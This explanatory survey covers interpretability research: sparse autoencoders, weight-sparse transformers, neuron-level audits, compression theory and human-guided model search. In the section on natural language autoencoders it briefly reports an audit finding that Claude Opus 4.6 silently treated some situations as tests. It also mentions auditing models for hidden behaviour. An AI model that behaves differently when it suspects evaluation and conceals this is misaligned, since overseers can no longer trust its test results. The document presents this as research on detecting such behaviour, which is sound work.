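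Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, that autoencoders learn more stable features than many researchers had thought. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers. Larger dictionaries kept many of the features from smaller ones, where many researchers had expected features to split into narrower ones. Dictionaries trained on different texts also shared the features that were common in both. Large enough dictionaries contained both general features and their more specific versions, which makes absorption less of a concern. This stability suggests that the features are more than accidents of training, though it doesn't show that people can interpret them.

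Some researchers have responded by measuring usefulness directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses specific safety problems and measures whether its methods help solve them.

### Removing most of the connections

Autoencoders add a sparse description of a language model without changing the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried making the model itself sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron interacts with only a few other parts of the model.

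After each ordinary training update, the program keeps the largest weights in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually reduces the number it keeps. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The team also limited the activations so that about a quarter were non-zero.

To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of parts and connections that could do the task well enough without the rest of the network. The program removed each part outside the circuit by replacing its activation with its average over the training text. The measure was the average number of connections left per task.

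Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted equally well overall. The circuits were also necessary for the task, since deleting just those parts from the full network severely damaged its performance.

One circuit determines how to close quoted text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

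A circuit this small can still be hard to understand, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They therefore studied three circuits by hand, which took about a researcher-day each. They had chosen tasks that looked simple, so a typical circuit would probably take longer.

The team's best evidence that it understood a circuit comes from one that decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. The team therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over forty, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in ten tokens. The model did fail on these lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The team also made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets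 by putting extra opening brackets in a comment earlier in the code. These predictions are a stricter test than describing the circuit, because they could have been wrong.

But the small diagrams leave out many connections. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components omitted from the simplified explanation add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues thought it would be difficult to trace the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance. That seriously limits anyone looking for behaviour they don't already suspect.

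Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Using a larger network with the same number of non-zero weights eases this trade-off, giving both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and it does not expect the method to produce interpretable models as capable as the best dense ones.

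Researchers may be able to use sparse models to explain dense ones. The team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type from double to single and translated that change, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. The effect was weaker on another task, and the team calls these results preliminary.

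### Is a shorter description easier to understand?

There is a theoretical case for continuing to optimise proxies like these. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat explanation as a problem of communication: describe what the network does to a person in as few bits as possible, while keeping errors below a chosen limit. Nobody can easily calculate the length of the best explanation for a human reader, so they use an upper limit on it, the sum of two costs:

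L_rep + L_int.

L_rep measures how much it takes to describe the network's parts and how they connect. L_int measures how much it takes to relate those parts to concepts the reader already has. A computer can calculate L_rep from the model alone, but L_int depends on the reader.

Gauderis and colleagues derive a rule for when compressing a network, which means rewriting it in a shorter form that does the same thing, makes it easier to explain:

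decrease in L_rep ≥ increase in L_int.

A rewrite that saves 30 bits of description improves the explanation if its new parts take 10 more bits to explain, but makes it worse if they take 40 more. Absorption could make an explanation worse in this way in an autoencoder. The merged feature saves an active unit, but the other feature then needs a longer label to be accurate, such as "starts with S, except in 'short'".

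The paper also states that compression always helps if the code used to measure length ensures that a shorter model is never harder to interpret. Such a code is an interpretability prior of the kind Lage and colleagues proposed. Gauderis and colleagues suggest giving shorter codes to sparse or hierarchical models, because they expect people to understand them more easily. That expectation can't be proved mathematically and has to be tested with readers. As practical support, the paper cites earlier successes with compression, including the weight-sparse transformers.

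The experiments with decision sets are a reason for caution, because giving recurring conditions arbitrary names compressed the rules but slowed readers down. In the paper's terms, the names reduced L_rep but may have increased L_int by more.

### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

In late 2026, several teams challenged the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that neurons are too tangled to study directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that researchers can describe a language model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. If this is right, sparsity is not a reason to prefer autoencoder features to neurons.

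In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each side a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

Earlier attempts found far fewer interpretable neurons. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI in 2023 rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's study of a small model the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Newer models may be easier to interpret, but the tools and standards have also changed, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% doesn't measure progress in the models.

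Whether a neuron has one job depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated, but one developed into the other during training. Cammarata also warns that the percentage changes with how many weak activations the researcher includes.

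A neuron can respond to a single feature that is not the one a reader is interested in, as the cat-and-car neuron shows. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, states that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. That would make the neuron more coherent, but it would still be a poor detector of cats.

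In a different kind of test, from Anthropic's research programme for fellows, Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the name "John" to the output. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

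Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. These tests are stronger evidence about what neurons do than lists of matching passages, because they show the effect of changing the network. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A reader may therefore understand each neuron but still have many to examine.

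In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received extra training.

A larger network can be sparser than a smaller one and still give a person more neurons to follow. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the network they studied and increase the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest,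 but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. The post did not test whether people can understand the neurons. In Lipton's terms, a network with 286,000 clearly labelled neurons active on each token might be decomposable, but no person could simulate it.

Others doubt that the explanations will hold where they are most needed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on and suggests testing those results on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. The post proposes a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The news report also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01%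 of the inner workings of top models. That need not contradict Cammarata's 90%, since labelling neurons is a small part of understanding how they work together.

### Training for a readable description

If sparsity is an unreliable proxy for interpretability, researchers could instead train features on an interpretability score. This is difficult because a language model must write and test a description of each feature to produce the score, and would have to do so again as the features change during training. Training could also produce features that score well with the language model without being clearer to people. In the autoencoder and neuron studies above, researchers calculated such scores only after training.

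*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this idea. Its autoencoder replaces the list of sparse features with ordinary text. One language model turns activations into a description, and another reconstructs the activations from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model being explained, and they are trained together with reinforcement learning to reduce the reconstruction error.

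The objective resembles a simulation score, because a description succeeds if a second language model can use it to recover the activations. But it does not reward descriptions for being interpretable or faithful, so a phrase that misleads people would not be penalised as long as the second model could decode it. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions still became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output, and the team used other methods to check the finding.

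Researchers have occasionally used human judges to compare network designs. In one earlier experiment, changing the function that neurons apply to their inputs increased the share of neurons with a clear hypothesis that a person could quickly find, from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. The change may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find, which a test of the neurons people could explain would not detect.

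## How can tests on people be part of the search for a model?

Researchers who test a model on people usually do so after choosing it. In 2018, Lage and colleagues made the tests part of the search. In their method, people work out a model's predictions by hand while a computer times them, and the times determine which model to test next and which to choose in the end.

Since user studies are expensive, the method uses computing freely and people's time sparingly:

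1. Train hundreds of models and keep those that are accurate enough.
2. Time people as they work out one model's predictions.
3. Use the times collected so far to estimate how long people would need for each untested model.
4. Pick the most promising model, test it on people, and repeat.

### Setting a standard for accuracy

The search maximises p(X|M) p(M), where p(X|M) rewards accuracy and the interpretability prior p(M) rewards ease of understanding. The team reasoned that experts often need a certain level of performance and may want the most interpretable model that reaches it. It therefore chose a likelihood that stops rewarding accuracy above a threshold:

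p(X|M) ∝ exp(−C × S(y)).

Here y is the error rate, C sets how severe the penalty is, and S is defined in three pieces:

- S(y) = 0 if y is at most (1 − β)ε
- S(y) = (y − (1 − β)ε)² / 4βε if y is between (1 − β)ε and (1 + β)ε
- S(y) = y − ε if y is larger

With ε = 0.0625 and β = 0.2, the penalty S is 0 for errors of up to 5%, 0.008 for an error of 7%, and 0.0375 for an error of 10%.

In practice, the team discarded every model below the threshold, so the remaining models all had the same likelihood and differed only in p(M). A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published Lage and colleagues' paper, suggested dropping the probabilities and looking for an accurate enough model that people can simulate quickly.

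The team trained 500 trees for each tree problem, randomly varying settings such as the maximum depth to get different trees. The accuracy threshold was 95% for the mushrooms, where the best trees reached 100%. For census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the threshold was 80% and the best trees reached 83%. A perfect mushroom tree therefore counted as no better than one that misclassified one mushroom in 20, an error rate that is acceptable in an experiment but too high for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

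The search can only find a model that is in this pool, and random training may miss the easiest one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster way to approximate the Rashomon set of small decision trees, which regularly recovers almost all of it. Using this method would give a better but larger pool, and people would still have time to test only a few of the trees.

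### Turning response times into a prior

In each question, the reader sees a diagram of the tree and the feature values for one case, and picks the tree's prediction. The human-interpretability score of model M on input x is

HIS(x, M) = max-RT − mean-RT(x, M),

where mean-RT is the readers' mean response time and max-RT is a cap. If the mean exceeds the cap, the score is zero. The prior p(M) is proportional to the average score over all inputs. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 14, 20 and 26 seconds on three inputs scores 46, 40 and 34, for an average of 40. Below the cap, maximising this score is the same as minimising the average response time.

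The team could not time people on thousands of mushrooms, so it estimated the average time from eight inputs. It used the same inputs for every tree so that no tree would look faster just because it had easier cases.

The team had no particular use for the models in mind, so it chose simulation as the task. The same search would work with another score, such as how often people notice a model's mistakes.

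### Choosing the next model to test

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a result for an untested model from the results for similar tested models. It also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which is larger when the tested models are less similar to the untested one. For trees, the team measured similarity by comparing how much each tree relies on each feature.

The calculation is simple when only one tested model is relevant. Let m be the typical response time, s the typical spread, t the time for the tested model, and k its similarity to the untested one, from 0 to 1. Then

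predicted time = m + k(t − m)

standard deviation = s√(1 − k²).

Suppose m is 18 seconds and s is 7 seconds. Model C resembles nothing tested so far, so k = 0 and its predicted time is 18 seconds, with a deviation of 7. Model D has a similarity of 0.96 to a tree that took 13.8 seconds, so its predicted time is about 14 seconds, with a deviation of about 2.

To choose between them, the method calculates a lower confidence bound,

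predicted time − κ × standard deviation,

and tests the model with the lowest value. The team used κ = 1.

| Model | Predicted time | Standard deviation | Lower bound, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| D | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The search tests C next, although D looks faster. D will probably be a little faster than the typical model, but C could be much faster, and testing C also reveals more about models that resemble it. A more cautious search would use a smaller κ, and with κ below 0.8 it would test D next.

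If readers then need 25 seconds for C, the method predicts worse scores for similar models and will probably test D next. If they need 10 seconds, C has the best score so far and the method turns to models like it. After the last quiz, the method chooses the model with the best measured score.

These predictions are only as good as the measure of similarity. A reviewer gave the example of two linear models, one with two features weighted 2 and 1, and another that adds 18 more features with weights of 0.01. The weights are almost identical, so the Gaussian process would predict almost the same response time for both, but a person would have to work through ten times as many features in the second model. The team listed better measures of similarity as future work.

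### Scoring a neural network through small trees

People cannot work through a network with hundreds of units by hand, so the method scores networks using small decision trees that each imitate the network near one input. The computer generates 10,000 variations on the input and records the network's prediction for each. It then fits deeper and deeper trees, up to ten levels, until one agrees with the network on at least 90% of a sample kept back for checking. People would work through this tree instead of the network.

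If the network makes the same prediction for nearly all the variations, a tree has nothing to explain. The method then counts the response time as zero and awards the full score. The network's overall score is

(share of inputs near a boundary) × (average score of the local trees) + (share elsewhere) × max-RT,

where a boundary is a place where the prediction changes.

Suppose the cap is 60 seconds. If 30% of one network's inputs are near a boundary and people take 20 seconds to read its local trees, its score is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54. If another network has 60% of its inputs near a boundary but people read its trees in 10 seconds, its score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 54. The networks tie, even though people read the second network's trees twice as fast, because fewer of the first network's inputs need explaining. This scoring is reasonable for someone checking typical cases but not for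 someone who mainly cares about inputs near a boundary.

Two reviewers doubted this part of the method because a network can be easy to explain around each input and still be hard to understand as a whole. The team trained 250 networks to predict forest type from terrain data, but used them only in simulations and never tested their local trees on people.

### What the simulations found

In the simulations, the team replaced people's response times with a proxy, so they knew which model was best. The four proxies were the number of nodes, the number of features, the average path length, and the average number of different features on a path.

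The best model by one proxy sometimes ranked far down by another. Someone who optimised the wrong proxy could therefore choose a model that was far from the best, even with perfect measurements.

The team then calculated the right proxy on a small sample of inputs. This often found a better model than calculating the wrong proxy on 1,000 inputs, though the networks needed larger samples than the trees. This result is the main argument for testing people on a few cases, because a noisy measure of the right thing can be more useful than an exact measure of something else. However, the only noise in the simulation came from the choice of inputs. Real response times also vary from person to person and moment to moment, so an eight-question quiz is less reliable than eight simulated measurements.

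Finally, the team ran the whole search 100 times for each proxy, testing ten models each time. For all four proxies, the search found better models than picking ten at random did.

### What happened with people

The team ran the search with graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, nine for the mushroom data and seven for the census data. They took ten quizzes of eight questions, each quiz about a different tree, and then two more about trees that were ranked best by a proxy.

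Average response times fell during the search and ended close to those for the two comparison trees. Practice probably explains some of the improvement. To estimate how much, the team had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person became about two seconds faster. The team judged this gain small compared with the differences between models, but one person is a weak basis for the estimate.

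The search ended at a tree with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and at one with few features on the census data. People's response times alone guided the search, since the computer had no access to these counts. If the difference is real, no single proxy would have been right for both problems. The quiz layout may have contributed, because it listed only the features in the tree, so a tree with fewer features gave people a shorter list to search.

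With so few readers, though, the team found no statistically significant differences. The final trees also took about as long to simulate as trees that a computer could have found with a proxy. When a reviewer raised this, Lage and colleagues replied that their work could be seen as evidence for using these proxies. The reviewer agreed but pointed out that it would be easier to get such evidence by building trees that differ on each proxy and testing them on people. A search that involves people is worth the effort if it finds a model or a principle that the proxies would miss, and this one did not clearly do so.

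The team had hoped to use crowd workers, who are cheaper and easier to find in large numbers. But it could not call the same workers back for each new model, so different people would have had to test different trees. In a pilot, 33 people tested a tree with medium path lengths and 24 tested one with long paths. The longer paths seemed slightly easier by mean time (30.9 seconds against 31.6) but harder by median time (30.3 seconds against 26.9). A full search with samples of this size would have cost about $1,000 and might still have picked the wrong tree.

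The team also did not report how accurate the final trees were on fresh data. It used the examples it kept back from training to decide which trees were accurate enough, so some trees may have passed by luck. A third set of examples would have shown whether the final trees met the standard.

### Is the fastest model the best understood?

The response times included wrong answers, so a model that people simulate quickly but incorrectly could score well. More than 85% of answers in these runs were correct, so the problem was probably small, but it could be larger with less skilled or less patient readers.

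Response time may also measure something close to a proxy, the number of steps needed to calculate a model's output. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people took longer to simulate a model as this operation count rose, and a few took more than 30 minutes to simulate a neural network. Searching for models that people can simulate quickly may therefore be partly an expensive way to search for models with few steps. The same people needed much less time to say what would happen if an input changed, another case in which response time depended on the task as well as the model.

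Sometimes the slower explanation is more useful. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* compared decision trees, written sentences and highlighted images as explanations for a digital assistant's directions in a driving simulator. The 30 participants were slowest with the trees but made fewer mistakes in a row. The researchers suggest that a tree made it easier to see why the last decision had been wrong. A search for the fastest explanation would have rejected the trees, though sentences did better on most other measures.

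People's reported confidence after seeing an explanation is not a good objective for the search, since less confidence is an improvement when the model is wrong. Confidence ratings do provide further evidence against relying on sparsity. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), professional analysts were less confident when explanations were sparser, and none of the standard metrics for explanations predicted greater clarity or confidence.

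In their 2019 study of decision sets, Lage and colleagues suggested that a real application might need a more specific measure than speed, accuracy or satisfaction. This could be the rate of false alarms when people have at most two minutes to think, or the number of publishable discoveries a model leads to.

Hoernle, Gal and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations*, chose between models by how often people answered questions correctly. Their data came from a museum exhibit in which students direct water between four habitats. The models divide an eight-minute record of the water into periods, to help teachers explain what happened. A setting called stickiness controls how readily a model starts a new period. The team compared models with ten stickiness values from 1 to 700, a model that estimated the value from the data, and a random division into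 periods.

Each of the 240 participants took one of two tests. Some looked for the one image out of five that came from a neighbouring period, and others decided which of two periods an image belonged to. Standard statistical criteria favoured a stickiness of 5, but people did best with values of 100 to 200, where they got 82% or 83% right. The model that estimated the stickiness did reasonably well by every measure, and people using it got 72% and 70% right on the two tests, so it could be a good choice when a user study is impossible.

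The result again depended on the test. When people chose between two periods, there was a clear peak at 100 to 150, but when they had to find the odd image out, no candidate did clearly best. With the random division, people got 53% right on both tests. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options but far above the 20% expected with five, so people could often spot the odd image without help from the model. The study used only two recordings, and it tested all 12 candidates on people, which would not be practical with 500.

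### Letting people change part of a model

A long response time shows that a model is hard to follow, but not what to change. In later methods, people answer questions about parts of a model instead.

Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, did this for medical records with hundreds of detailed codes. Their model groups the codes into familiar concepts and makes its prediction from those. A patient has the concept "anxiety", for example, if any code on the anxiety list appears in the record. The user starts each list with one code, and the computer proposes others:

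1. It ranks the remaining codes by how much each would improve the model's accuracy, and keeps the top 5%.
2. From these, it proposes the code the user is most likely to accept, judging by earlier answers about similar codes.
3. If the user accepts, it adds the code to the list and refits the model. If not, the list stays the same.

A user might accept "generalized anxiety" but reject "other insomnia", even if adding insomnia would improve the predictions. Every list must therefore be acceptable to the user, however accurate it is.

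The researchers tested the method with simulated users, who accepted every code on a prewritten list. After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts matched the intended ones for 78% of cases in a set of psychiatric records, compared with 65% for the best alternative. The method predicted which patients would receive an antipsychotic drug with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 67% for a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees. Real users may be less consistent than the simulated ones, and may accept a code that sounds right but makes the concept worse.

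Other systems let people choose from a Rashomon set. *TimberTrek* (2022) displays thousands of accurate decision trees in one diagram, grouped by their rules, so that a user can look for one that makes sense. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) is closer to the 2018 method. It first searches for the most accurate models, then uses a pathologist's assessments of the models' explanations to guide a second search.

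Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, applied the idea to image models. These models compare parts of a new photograph with stored examples, called prototypes, and add up the similarities using a weight for each prototype. The team keeps the prototypes fixed and describes all the sets of weights w that are nearly as good as the best set, w*:

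½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*) ≤ allowed increase in loss.

The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. When a user rejects a prototype, the computer searches for a solution in which that prototype's weight is zero.

Suppose two prototypes, with weights w₁ and w₂, are nearly interchangeable, and the increase in loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + 0.1(w₁ − w₂)². The best weights are 1 and 1. Setting w₁ to 0 adds 1.1 to the loss if w₂ stays at 1, but only 0.36 if w₂ rises to 1.8. If the allowed increase is 0.5, the user can remove the first prototype as long as the second one's weight changes too.

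To test the system, the team added coloured squares to photographs of birds, so that the model learned to recognise some species by their squares. The team then asked 31 people recruited online to remove the prototypes that focused on squares. They removed 81 on average, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The computing took about 2 minutes per person, compared with 94 for an earlier method. Separately, the team reduced a skin-lesion model from 21 prototypes to 12 and improved its accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The system flagged one further prototype as essential, and when the team removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

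This makes it practical for people to correct a model in one sitting. It is less clear whether they would find the faults themselves, because the participants knew to look for coloured squares.

### A different model for each person

Lage's team averaged times across readers to find one model for everybody, but the best model may differ from person to person. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) ran a separate search for each user. They trained 92 similarly accurate models that predict demand for rental bikes and show each feature's effect as a graph. The models differed in how many features they used, how detailed the graphs were, and how many combined effects of two features they included.

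Participants rated how helpful the models were. After each rating, the computer updated its estimate of that person's preferences, drew one plausible set of preferences from the estimate, and showed the model that best suited that set. Like the lower confidence bound, this approach sometimes tries uncertain options instead of the current favourite.

The 53 people in this group ended up with 44 different models, which the team interprets as evidence that people have distinct needs. But if each person had picked one of the 92 models at random, the group would be expected to end up with about 40 different ones, so the count alone could reflect either personal preferences or noise. The team's better evidence is that individuals rated many of the settings consistently, although a handful of random ratings can also look consistent.

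Personalisation also didn't help people use the models. Everyone wrote five insights for a manager, and the researchers scored these out of six. The average score was 1.82 for people with a personalised model and 1.88 for 55 others with a random one. The two groups found their models about equally easy to use. All the models may have been easy enough to use already, since they had at most five features. Most of the insights just described the graphs, so the task may also have been too simple to reveal a difference in understanding.

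### Experts who give reasons

In the most recent work, experts explain in words what is wrong with a model. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) introduced HACHI, a system in which an AI agent reads clinical notes and searches for a few yes-or-no questions that predict an outcome. The answers go into a simple linear model. Clinicians and data scientists review the result for an hour or two. The data scientists then turn the criticism into new instructions or code, and the agent searches again.

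One of the models predicts which children with a head injury have a traumatic brain injury, using five questions. Its AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy described earlier, was already 0.92 after the first round, but the experts found serious problems:

- **Round 1:** One question asked about a brain bleed, which doctors usually discover from a scan. Many of the children had come from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes. The team removed these cases, and the AUC fell to 0.90.
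- **Round 2:** A normal score on a standard test of consciousness increased the predicted risk, which made no medical sense. The team required the direction of each effect to match medical expectations, and the AUC stayed at 0.90.
- **Round 3:** The AUC was 0.93 at one hospital campus but only 0.71 at the other, which had supplied far fewer cases. After the team gave the campuses equal weight, the figures were 0.93 and 0.80, and the overall AUC was 0.91.

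A search based on accuracy and response time would probably have kept the question about a brain bleed, which is easy to read and predicts the diagnosis very well. The experts rejected it because they knew at what point doctors learn about a bleed. Their feedback lowered the model's measured accuracy but made the model more useful.

In a second project, the team predicted kidney injury after surgery. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.73 over three rounds, after a clinician pointed out that the agent had ignored the type of surgery. The AUC also rose from 0.61 to 0.76 on patients from a later period, which is stronger evidence because the improvement held for new cases.

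Feng and colleagues did not measure how well anyone understood the models, and the experts who reviewed them belonged to the team that developed the system. All the data came from one medical centre's past records. *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), which discusses the project, reports that clinicians gave much broader feedback than the developers had expected, and attributes this to an interface that let them choose what to review and in what order. Such open feedback is hard to reduce to a score that can be compared across hundreds of models, as response times can. A clinician's objection to a question in one model applies only to that model, and someone has to interpret it before the search can use it. Other researchers have tried to learn a general measure from people's survey answers or choices between pairs of models, so that a computer can score new models without asking people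 again.

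## Can people's answers be turned into a reusable measure?

A reusable measure relates a model's visible features to answers that people have already given. A computer can then apply it to thousands of candidate models during a search, including ones that nobody has seen.

### A formula for scoring formulas

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* tried this on mathematical formulas. Its survey asked people to work out a formula's output or describe its behaviour. A computer randomly generated the 1,000 formulas from four variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. The team recruited 334 people through university departments, Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions, giving 2,672 answers in total, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

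With fewer than three answers per formula, the team could not score each formula separately. Instead, it described every formula with four counts:

- **Size:** the number of variables, constants and operations.
- **Operations:** the number of operations of any kind.
- **Non-arithmetic operations:** powers, roots, sines and cosines.
- **Consecutive compositions:** how often one non-arithmetic operation directly follows another, as in the sine of a square root.

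The team merged the answers for formulas with the same four counts into one sample and dropped any sample with fewer than ten answers, which left 73. Each sample's label was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 80% of the answers were right and the average confidence was 3 on a scale of 1 to 4, which rescales to 0.67, the label would be 0.53.

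Very different results can produce the same label. A group that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.33 scores 0.30, and so does a group that is right 45% of the time with a confidence of 0.67. The second group is in more danger because its members are often wrong and fairly confident. Merging also treats both kinds of question as equally good tests of understanding.

The team then fitted a linear model to the 73 samples, using a mixture of the lasso and ridge penalties:

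score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive compositions.

Two formulas of the same size show what this adds to a simple count:

| | (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) | sin(cos(sin(√(x₁x₂)))) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 | 7 |
| Operations | 3 | 5 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 0 | 4 |
| Consecutive compositions | 0 | 4 or 3 |
| Score | 76.2 | 43.6 or 48.1 |

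The second formula has two possible scores because the published definition does not specify how to count compositions in a chain of functions. A chain of four could count as four compositions, or as three, because only three of the functions take another's result as input. Either way, the second formula scores far below the first, although a search that minimised size would rank them equally.

With these weights, adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while taking the sine of another function's result lowers it by 8.6, about as much as adding nine or ten variables.

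To test the measure, the team repeatedly fitted it to 72 samples and predicted the remaining one. The test R² was 0.545, so the four counts accounted for a little over half of the variation in the labels. The rest could come from properties that the counts miss, or from chance, since some samples contained as few as ten answers. The figure applies to groups of formulas, and predicting how one person will do on one formula is harder.

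### Searching with the learned measure

The team used its measure in genetic programming, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. The search starts with 1,000 random formulas, creates new ones by swapping pieces between them and making small changes, and keeps the best. After 100 rounds, it produces a Pareto front of formulas that trade prediction error against a second objective. That objective was the learned measure in one version of the search and size in the other. The published code, *pyNSGP*, lets users switch between the two with a single setting.

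The team ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 data sets. At the accurate end of the fronts, the search with the learned measure had significantly lower error on training examples for 12 data sets and on new examples for nine. Its formulas were often longer than those from the other search but typically had fewer non-arithmetic operations.

These comparisons match formulas by their position on each search's own front, so the more accurate formula may also be harder to read, as some of the median results show. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1. The penalty is the number of points the learned measure subtracts from 79.1.

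| Data | Second objective | Size | Penalty | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Size | 4 | 7.4 | 0.338 |
| Boston house prices | Learned measure | 5 | 2.0 | 0.332 |
| Airfoil | Size | 5 | 2.3 | 0.586 |
| Airfoil | Learned measure | 5 | 2.0 | 0.586 |
| Airfoil | Learned measure | 13 | 5.5 | 0.519 |

The house-price results favour the method. The learned measure led to a formula that was one part longer and about as accurate, but much easier to read if the survey's finding about non-arithmetic operations holds. The airfoil results are less convincing. The most accurate formulas there had more parts and a higher penalty, and the two searches did equally well at a size of five. For the airfoil data, the learned measure mainly gave the user more formulas to choose from, including some that were more accurate but more complicated.

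The team suggests that part of the gain comes from a more diverse search. Many formulas have the same size, so when size is the second objective, the most accurate formula of each size beats all others of that size. The learned measure uses four counts, which allow finer distinctions, so more formulas survive and the search is less likely to settle early on a poor solution. The fronts were indeed consistently larger with the learned measure. Another measure that distinguishes formulas as finely might have improved accuracy just as much, even if it had nothing to do with understanding.

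The claim that the resulting formulas are easier to interpret is based on the team's own inspection. Nobody tested the claim directly by giving the final formulas from both searches to a new group of people and comparing their answers.

### Learning one person's preferences

The survey produced one measure for everyone. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) built ML-PIE, a system that learns a separate measure for each user while the search is running. The user sees two formulas from the current search and clicks on the one they find more interpretable. A small neural network learns from these choices, and the search uses its score as the second objective.

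The network is a ranking network, which means that it learns an order and its scores have no meaning on their own. It calculates a score for each formula from six counts: the four from the survey, the number of constants and the number of different variables. If the user prefers the first formula, the loss is

−(first score − second score).

Suppose the network scores the formulas 0.2 and 0.5 and the user picks the first. The loss is 0.3, and training reduces it by raising the first score and lowering the second. People find it easier to choose between two formulas than to rate each one out of ten.

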